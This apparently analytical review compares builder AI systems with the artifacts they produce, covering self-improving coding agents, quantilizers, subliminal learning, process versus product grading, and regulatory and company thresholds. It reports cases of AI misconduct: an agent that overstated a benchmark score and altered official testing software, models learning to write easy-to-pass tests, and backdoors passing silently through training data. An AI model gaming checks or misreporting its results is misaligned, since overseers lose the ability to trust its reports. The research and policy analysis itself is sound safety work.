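Any of these comparisons can change if one system has more resources than the other. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) writes a system's performance as P(s, b, D, E), where s is the system, b its budget, D the distribution of tasks and E the outside support it receives. To compare two systems, a tester has to keep b, D and E the same for both.

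The budget covers computing power and running time. The Sampler beats the Planner if both get one second but loses if both get 12 days, so a tester should compare builder and artifact at several budgets. Outside support includes tools and access. An artifact with an internet connection may outperform a builder without one, even if the builder would do better if both were connected.

If the builder can make the artifact and use it as a tool for any goal it likes, then given enough time it can bring about everything the artifact can, and no artifact could be stronger than its builder. For the question to make sense, the tester has to measure what the builder can do without building.

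The number of copies can matter more than the strength of each one. Suppose the task is to find a flaw in a program, and anyone can check whether a reported flaw is real. The builder succeeds in 60% of its attempts, at $10 each. The artifact succeeds in only 10%, but each attempt costs 10 cents. If the attempts are independent, at least one of n copies of the artifact finds a flaw with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

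| Comparison | Builder | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 60% | 10% |
| One attempt by the builder, nine by the artifact | 60% | 61% |
| $10 each | 60% | 99.997% |

The artifact is much weaker per copy but much stronger for the same money. The second result depends on the copies succeeding or failing independently. If the artifact can always find the flaw in 10% of programs and never in the rest, a hundred copies still succeed on only 10%. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. The original banking agent in *Beneath the Surface* succeeded in 27.4% of its attempts. If it had had that same independent chance on every task, it would have solved about 92% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it solved 54.6%. A tester therefore has to run the copies instead of calculating their results.

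An agent that costs more per attempt can also be worth using if it needs fewer attempts. One of the improved banking agents cost about 15% more per attempt than the original, but in four attempts it solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once, which was slightly more than the original solved in eight, at a lower total cost.

A comparison that holds everything equal shows which system has the better design. Someone who wants to know what will happen after release should compare the systems as people will run them. A company might run one copy of an expensive builder and 10,000 copies of a cheap artifact, in which case an equal test would be misleading.

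### Can the artifact build something stronger in turn?

An artifact that does poorly at ordinary tasks might still be good at building other systems, and those systems might be stronger than anything tested so far.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code, while its underlying language model stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical program it is named after, changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of every working version. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from the archive, and is more likely to pick agents that have high scores and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it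 to its code.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. Progress was slower when the original agent had to write all the new versions, which is some evidence that later versions were better builders.

Zhang and colleagues chose parents by coding score because they assumed that a better coder would be better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting your own code is a coding task, but *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the whole approach depends on this assumption. An agent that got better at writing poems would have no obvious advantage in rewriting its own code.

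Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which first appeared in October 2025, found that the assumption holds only weakly. They propose scoring an agent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. Their ideal measure, clade-metaproductivity, is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so they estimate it with

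tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose one agent passes 30 of its 60 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 140, for a clade score of 70/200, or 35%. Another agent passes 24 of its 60 tests and its descendants pass 96 of 140, for a clade score of 120/200, or 60%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favor the first agent because it passed more tests itself, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to favor the second because its descendants did better.

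The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents at random, with higher odds for those with high clade scores. It also treats creating an agent and testing one as separate decisions, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. With a limit of 800 tests, it creates about 55 agents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues then checked how well each method's score predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. SICA is another self-improving coding agent.

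| Method | Score it uses | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA | Agent's own | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

To keep the comparison fair, the clade score excludes the branch that contained the best descendant. The comparison also gives more weight to agents with more tests behind their scores. Without this weighting, the clade score's lead over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench Verified (0.512 against 0.444) but grows on Polyglot.

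An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The setup may explain some of the mismatch. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the new versions while the weaker GPT-5 mini took the tests, so an agent's score came from a different model than the one that wrote its descendants. Agents with more descendants will also tend to have a higher-scoring best descendant, partly by luck.

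The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in processor time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385.

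Work from 2026 has found weaknesses in clade scoring. Fu and colleagues point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests its agents on randomly chosen tasks, so an agent can score well because it got easy ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade score but lets agents learn from several failures at once and from other branches of the family tree. With 200 tests each, its system raised the same starting agent from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. Gains made using a clade score also may not carry over to other tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test not used in its development, the Huxley agent scored 13.3%, while the unmodified agent scored 16.7%.

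*Beneath the Surface* reports a more direct experiment. In each of four groups, four agents produced three children each by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent never produced the largest average improvement in its group. This is only weak evidence for the mismatch, because it would happen about 32% of the time ((3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32) even if scores had nothing to do with building ability. A high-scoring agent also has less room to improve.

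In all these systems the agent modifies itself, so the builder is also the system being improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows why this makes building ability hard to measure. Suppose any builder can improve system A by 0.1 and system B by 0.8. If an early builder works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears 0.7 better, although the two are equally good.

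Their solution is a swap test, in which both builders start from the same system with the same budget and the tester compares what they produce. This is also the right test for an artifact. The builder and the artifact get the same starting materials, and the tester measures the strength of what each one makes. Of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, Chen and colleagues found only four that had used a swap test.

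Current agents can improve their scaffolds more easily than they can improve how models learn. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested how well six AI systems, in various configurations, could improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. The existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1. In August 2026, the average score was 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250, a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to the best possible result. More than half of the submissions that changed anything did not change the learning method.

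### A relative limit or a fixed one

A rule on what AI systems may build could forbid any artifact stronger than its builder, or any artifact above a fixed strength. Most of the thresholds that AI companies set for dangerous capabilities are fixed limits.

Suppose there were a reliable scale of strength on which serious danger begins at 100. A builder at 20 that makes an artifact at 60 breaks the relative limit, although neither is seriously dangerous. A builder at 150 that makes an artifact at 140 complies with it, although both are. The relative limit would also ban ordinary chess programs and calculators, unless it used a broad score on which they do badly. That score could fail to flag an artifact that is narrow but dangerous.

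An advantage of the relative limit is that a tester only needs to know whether the artifact or its builder is stronger, so head-to-head contests could enforce it without an agreed scale. To show that an artifact complies, the tester needs an upper bound on the artifact's strength and a lower bound on the builder's. Ordinary tests can supply the lower bound. A builder that deliberately does badly only makes its own limit stricter, but an artifact that deliberately does badly may pass even though it exceeds the limit.

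Small errors can also compound over generations. If a tester can't detect differences of less than 5%, each artifact could be almost 5% stronger than its builder without anyone noticing. After 20 generations, the last artifact could be about 2.65 times as strong as the original builder (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). Comparing each artifact only with its own builder can also miss an increase when wins form a cycle. If A builds B and B builds C, B may lose to A and C may lose to B, while C beats A.

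A fixed limit doesn't drift in this way, and the tester can ignore the builder. But it still requires an upper bound on the artifact's optimization power and a scale whose numbers keep their meaning. Elo ratings change with the pool of players, and bits of steering change with the default distribution. It is also hard to decide where to set the limit before anyone has seen what systems near that level can do.

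Neither limit works if it applies to each copy separately. A thousand artifacts just below the fixed level may together be far above it, and a thousand copies that are each as strong as the builder still comply with the relative limit. The Learner could meet both limits because it does nothing until somebody gives it an objective and data, so the tester would also have to score the models it can train.

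The fixed limit makes more sense for preventing harm, because the damage an artifact can do doesn't depend on how strong its builder was. The best argument for a relative limit is that people may be relying on the builder to check the artifact's work or shut it down. In that case, an artifact that can outplay its builder is a problem even at a level of strength that would otherwise be safe.

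## Why can a well-conducted process yield a dangerous artifact?

Any limit on what AI systems may build requires a score for the artifact. Such scores are hard to get, but supervising the builder can't replace them, because a builder can produce a dangerous artifact even when each of its steps is careful, honest and ordinary. Quantilizers are a good test case because there is a proven limit on how far a quantilizer can stray from ordinary behavior.

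### A quantilizer that builds an optimizer

A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions. Suppose a builder is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and one of its possible actions is to write and run a powerful optimizer. Programmers rarely do that, so the base distribution gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that

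Q(a) ≤ b(a) / q

where b(a) is the base probability of an action a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer drops the worst 99% of the distribution and multiplies the rest by 100, so that the probabilities still add up to one. No action can gain more than that. Our builder therefore writes the optimizer with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

Any action that falls entirely within the top 1% gets exactly 100 times its base probability. Writing a powerful optimizer will often fall in that range because it gets good results, so the hundredfold increase is realistic and not just a worst case.

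A risk of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for one decision, but a builder makes many. Over 1,000 independent decisions at this limit, the chance that it writes the optimizer at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it had drawn its actions directly from the base distribution, the chance would have been about 1%.

One could grade the builder by its KL divergence from the base distribution, which is the average of log₂ [Q(a) / b(a)] over the actions it picks. The ratio Q(a) / b(a) is never more than 1/q, which is 100 here, so the divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per choice. This limit is the same whether the builder writes the Table, the Sampler or the Learner, because picking one program out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits no matter what the program can do once it runs.

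Yudkowsky's measure doesn't help if you apply it to the builder's actions instead of the artifact's results. With the base distribution as the default, a random action from the top 1% scores about 8.1 bits on average, whatever the builder makes.

The artifact doesn't inherit the builder's restraint either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too.

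### Is the harm already in the average?

A good reply to all this uses another of Taylor's results, which MIRI reports. Relying on a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times the expected cost of relying on its base distribution. This follows from Carey's inequality, because no costly action becomes more than 100 times as likely. If "cost" includes all of an action's consequences, it includes whatever an artifact does later, so nobody has to score dangerous artifacts separately.

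For example, suppose an action from the base distribution does $10 of harm on average. If an action creates an optimizer that does $1 billion of damage, its base probability can be at most 1 in 100 million, because a higher probability would by itself push the average above $10. The quantilizer picks that action with a probability of at most 1 in a million, and the total expected harm is at most $1,000 per choice.

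The arithmetic is right, but the limit depends on the $10 average. In the earlier example, the base probability of writing the optimizer was 1 in 100,000. If that optimizer would do $1 billion of damage, it contributes $10,000 to the average, and the limit on the quantilizer's expected harm is at least $1 million. To know which limit applies, we have to know how much damage the artifacts in the base distribution would do, so we still need the artifact score that the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

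We are unlikely to learn the probability of a dangerous action from experience. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100 million, we would need about 300 million trials in which the action never occurred. If it did occur, that trial might itself cause the damage. The record of human programmers is also limited, because it covers only what their programs did on past computers, and the same program can do more on a larger one.

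*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes the beliefs that would make quantilizing the best choice. The agent thinks its utility function is wrong in some unknown way, but that the error is small on average under the base distribution. The error could be concentrated in the few options that look best, so the agent should spread its choices over the whole top fraction. A quantilizer therefore acts as if the average error had a known limit, whether or not that limit holds.

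Another problem, raised in the discussion of that post, is that a simple base distribution doesn't clearly separate policies that create optimizers from policies that don't, and the ones that do tend to rank near the top. If those policies make up 0.6% of the base distribution and all rank in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 creates an optimizer 60% of the time.

The guarantee on expected harm also fails if an action can have large hidden benefits, so Carey requires an upper limit on how good the effects outside the utility function can be. Suppose there are two equally likely actions, one with $1 million of hidden harm and one with $1 million of hidden benefit. The average harm is zero, so for q = 0.5, a guarantee of "at most twice the average" would mean no expected harm. But if the harmful action has the higher utility, the quantilizer always picks it.

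Finally, a builder usually has to learn its base distribution by watching people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that must stay close, in KL divergence, to a learned imitation of a trusted policy. Such an agent can still stray from the trusted policy itself, because a cautious imitator gives some probability to anything it can't rule out. Suppose the imitator has observed 10,000 actions, none of which released a self-copying program. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, still gives releasing one a probability of about 1 in 10,000 next time, even if the people would never do it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise this to 1 in 100.

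Quantilizing can still be useful in practice. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simple games with flawed reward functions. They all got higher true scores than agents that simply maximized the flawed reward, but in two games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied.

### Short code and large budgets

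Process scores often depend on size, such as lines of code, hours of work or the computing power the builder used. The Learner looks harmless by all of these measures. It is a few pages of tidy code, and a reviewer could check every line without finding a fault. Its strength comes from the objective, data and computing power that people give it afterwards.

A training program may set its compute budget in a single line. In Jones's Hex experiments, a hundredfold increase in training compute added about 1,000 Elo points, so editing that line could produce a model that beats the original in more than 99% of games.

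*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) describes a real case of a tiny change with a large effect. An agent running on GLM-5.2 trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, which solved one and two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The agent then noticed that a setting was accidentally limiting answers to 2,048 tokens, and after it corrected the setting, each version solved seven. Most of their measured ability depended on one number in a configuration file, and no measure of the builder's effort would show how much that number mattered.

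### Reasonable steps towards an unreasonable whole

Suppose the builder from the scheduling example works in five steps:

1. It writes a program that trains a scheduling model, because the factory gets new job lists every day.
2. It moves the objective into a settings file, so that nobody has to edit the code when costs change.
3. It gives the program access to all the company's data, because more data makes better models.
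4. It schedules a new training run every night.
5. It lets the program rent extra computers when training is running late.

An engineer might approve each step without ever approving the system that results. That system trains new models for whatever objective is in a file, on all the company's information, with no fixed limit on computing power and nobody watching.

The mathematics of quantilizers has the same gap. Suppose each of the five steps has a base probability of 1 in 100, given the steps before it, and ranks above every alternative because it brings the most useful system closer. A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with q = 0.01 is certain to take all five, completing a plan that the base distribution would produce once in 10 billion attempts. Each step stays within the limit of 6.6 bits, but the whole plan uses 33 bits.

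A quantilizer that chose the whole plan at once would pick it with a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing whole plans avoids the compounding, but the builder then needs a trusted distribution over entire projects and has to commit before seeing how the early steps turn out.

A reviewer can make a similar correction by asking, after each step, what the whole system could now do, but this evaluates the artifact rather than the process.

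### Traits that the training data doesn't reveal

Even a complete inspection of an artifact's training data may miss something important. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

In the experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without telling it about the animal. When they then ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the teacher's.

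Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10,000 lists in which a reader would have seen only three-digit numbers. They asked the student 50 questions about preferences, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of its answers contained the word "wolf". After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, up to 50.4% did.

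The effect was fragile, however. The figure was 50.4% when training and testing both included the same standard introduction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), but fell to 12.9% when the test left it out. The result also depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

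Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that LoRA isn't necessary. A small model, Pythia-160M, picked up the preference even when they trained all its weights. They also tested whether the teacher and the student have to be the same model. They varied the training settings over thousands of runs, and counted a run as a success if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students' data came from a teacher without the preference.

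| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. The main concern is a builder that generates training data with the same model it is about to train, or a close relative. Training on model-generated text is common. In the runs that Lim and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the training experiments with an identifiable data source used at least some.

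Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made new lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's lists, with no other pattern. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models, so frequency doesn't explain the whole signal.

A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which student models also picked up abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. Inspectors have trouble finding such traits in the data because they don't know what to look for. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), earlier methods for finding or suppressing the signal required knowing the trait in advance.

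*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead identifies the trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without looking at the training data. This is promising, but it examines the artifact rather than the process, and the method as described works from LoRA add-ons, which not every builder uses.

### Two studies that grade process and product

If good processes reliably produced a certain kind of artifact, a process score could replace an artifact score. Two studies of agents that train language models provide a rough check of that assumption.

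Zheng and colleagues collected 350 records of such agents at work. They had GLM-5.3 grade each decision by whether the agent had understood the evidence, made a sensible choice and carried it out properly. GLM-5.3 rated 92.42% of the 90,738 decisions as high-quality.

This doesn't show that good decisions lead to good models. Zheng and colleagues kept only runs that passed checks for cheating and closed more than half the gap between the base model and its official version, so we can't tell whether the failed runs had worse decisions. The successful runs also averaged about 20 problematic decisions each. In a few cases, the agent waited for a test to finish without checking that it had started.

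Zheng and colleagues then used the records to train GLM-5.3 as a builder and scored the models it built on PostTrainBench. The original GLM-5.3 scored 36.56. After training on all the decisions, it scored 45.61. After training on only the good ones, it scored 48.24 with about a quarter less training text. They also tried two other ways of selecting training data.

| GLM-5.3 learned from | Its own decisions rated good | Score of the models it built |
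|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 87.25% | 45.61 |
| Steps that mattered most to the outcome | 90.16% | 43.21 |
| Everything except failed tool calls | 91.65% | 45.12 |
| Good decisions only | 96.11% | 48.24 |

The builder with the best decisions made the best models, but the builder with the worst decisions made the second-best. In four of the six possible pairs of builders, the one with the better process score also made the better models.

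The differences may be partly luck. The original GLM-5.3's three runs on the writing test ranged from 25.8 to 52.6, and a swing of that size on this test alone changes the overall score by 2.6 points, which is as large as the gain from leaving out the bad decisions. However, the builder trained on good decisions beat the one trained on all decisions in each of the six tests.

The grades have a weakness too. GLM-5.3 picked the training examples, so the trained builder may have learned to make decisions that GLM-5.3 rates highly. Human reviewers accepted 97.5% of the grades in a sample of 400, but they saw each grade and its reasons before judging.

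Even if good decisions do lead to strong models, a high process score shouldn't reassure someone worried about danger, because it would be a sign of a more powerful artifact.

Lim and colleagues studied 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that a process can go well and still produce a weak artifact. The agents reliably carried out their plans. They finished the training procedure, diagnosed failures, fixed bugs and, on average, improved on the base model in every test. But they almost never changed the plan. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments, only 74 (2.1%) differed in the training method, the source of the data or the sequence of training stages.

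The plan depended more on the agent than on the task. In the runs where Lim and colleagues could identify the first plan, Claude Code started by training all of the model's weights 72% of the time, while Codex CLI started with a small add-on such as LoRA 90% of the time. When Lim and colleagues added a second AI agent to review the results, the first agent accepted all 22 of its suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. On one coding test, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and instead trained 14 variations on its original approach.

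Lim and colleagues then went back to the middle of three finished runs and told the agent to switch to a particular new strategy, with the same time remaining.

| Test | Agent continued by itself | Asked to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

When asked to reconsider, the agent kept its original strategy in all three runs. Telling it to use a new strategy raised its GSM8K score by 17.44 points. (The 48.0% is less precise because it comes from a sample of 150 questions.) There was only one run of each kind, and Lim and colleagues chose the new strategy and when to introduce it after seeing the result of the original run. They showed that a much better model was possible, but not that switching strategies usually helps.

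One decision can therefore matter more to the artifact than the quality of all the others. A reviewer who graded the agent's GSM8K work step by step could have given it high marks and still not known whether the model would score 48% or 65%. The weaker model is also poor evidence of what the builder can make, since anyone could get the stronger one by adding an instruction.

### What process scores are good for

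An artifact score doesn't show how the builder got it. In one of Lim and colleagues' preliminary runs, an agent running on Anthropic's Fable 5 reported that its model scored 13.3% on AIME 2025. The agent had run the test in an unofficial way, and the official score was zero. Some of the Fable 5 records also showed changes to the official testing software. A reviewer can find this kind of cheating, as well as training on test questions, by reading the record of the run.

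Reviewers can also score the process before anybody runs the artifact. Testing a sufficiently dangerous program could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, whereas reading the plan is safe. A reviewer who can't tell how strong the nightly training system would be can still refuse to let it rent its own computers.

Training a system on grades for individual steps, called process supervision, can also improve results. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models to recognize good solutions to competition mathematics problems. One learned from human grades for each step, and the other from whether the final answer was right. When each model chose among many attempted solutions, the first picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems and the second for 72.4%.

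But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because the conclusion of a proof is true if every step is valid. A program can be harmful even if every line of its code is sensible.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends step-by-step grading to agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick early and collect the reward later. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. With ordinary training, it learns to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer rewards the tests based on whether they look like good tests, and nothing that happens later affects that reward, so the model has no reason to make them easy.

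This would remove one reason for a builder to create a dangerous artifact, namely that the artifact might earn the builder rewards later. It wouldn't help if the overseer approved a dangerous artifact by mistake. The overseer has to predict where each step will lead, and when the step is "write the Learner", that means predicting what people will train with it.

Overseers also have a lot to read. Zheng and colleagues' records contain about 260 decisions per run, so in practice AI models will do much of the grading.

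Checking whether an agent carried out its plan is probably easier than judging whether the plan was good, and the human audit of GLM-5.3's grades suggests that AI models can do this checking fairly well. Judging the plan is closer to what *TASTE* measures. In Lim and colleagues' three comparisons, the differences between the artifacts came from the plan, so people with little time to review a builder's work should start with the plan.

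## What do laws and company policies count today?

Most of the laws count the computing power used to train a model, which is a measure of the process that produced it. AI companies' policies on AI research mostly measure how much of that research a system can do, or how fast AI is improving. A few rules are based on what the finished model can do, but none of them uses a general measure of optimization power.

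### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model gets this status if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this, without requiring a test, of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* traces this threshold to Article 51(2). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than the computing power suggests.

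The Commission can also give a model below the line this status because of its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size and computing power but also its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. These criteria come closer to an artifact score than anything else in these laws. The standard is also relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving, so a model that qualified in 2025 might not qualify on capabilities today.

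Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a difference if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a substitute threshold, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

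The rules are less clear about a modification that uses little computing power but has a large effect. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the significant difference as the test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power. A company that relied on the FAQ would only need to check how much computing power its modification used.

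The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run counts as part of the same model's life, however much it changes the model. The original provider is therefore responsible even for small changes, while an outsider who makes the same changes may have no provider duties. An outsider who does become a provider is responsible only for the modification.

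### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as a general model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

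Large frontier developers, which also have annual revenues above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* adds that they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore uses a process score to determine who must assess a model, but lets the developer choose how to measure what the model can do.

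New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs to get similar abilities. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing power.

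Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment to New York's law removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, so the definition now follows California's. The amendment also replaced a test of how much a developer spends on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test. The distillation clause was unusual because it classified a model by the model it came from. Without it, a student that took 10²⁴ operations to train is not a frontier model, even if it is nearly as capable as a teacher that is one.

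### Company thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI systems that help build AI. Each policy covers both how much research a system can do and the pace of progress.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development for a Critical model.

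*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category with no outside evaluators in the safety report for GPT-5.5. Both objections seem right. AI systems are already superhuman at some research tasks, and without a criterion OpenAI can decide for itself which tasks count.

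Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a similar division. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached one level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. It reached another if people had used it to speed up AI development and progress was substantially faster than in the past. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps critical levels for machine learning research and groups them with misalignment. These levels matter even for a model used only inside the company, because Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgment.

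Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most exact definition. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, either of two conditions is enough:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It must be plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

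The normal rate is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year, which multiplies to a gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the work may not produce twice the progress.

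| Company | Threshold for the builder's work | Threshold for the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: like an engineer assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Automates any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past |
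| Anthropic | Replaces all research staff, at up to five times the cost | Twice the pace without significant AI help |

None of these thresholds limits how strong a particular artifact can be. The pace thresholds use artifact scores, because measuring how fast AI is improving requires measuring successive models, but they depend on how fast those scores rise. Very strong models could be developed at a steady pace without crossing them.

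The companies do set limits for finished models in other areas. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. That threshold would apply whether people or an AI built the system.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report dated September 22, addresses both conditions. It says the model is far from substituting for the company's researchers, and that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Outside tests were consistent with this. Opus 5.5's research abilities were at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 covers the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers,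 several measures of how much it speeds up work inside the company, the trend in an index of capabilities, and tests by METR.

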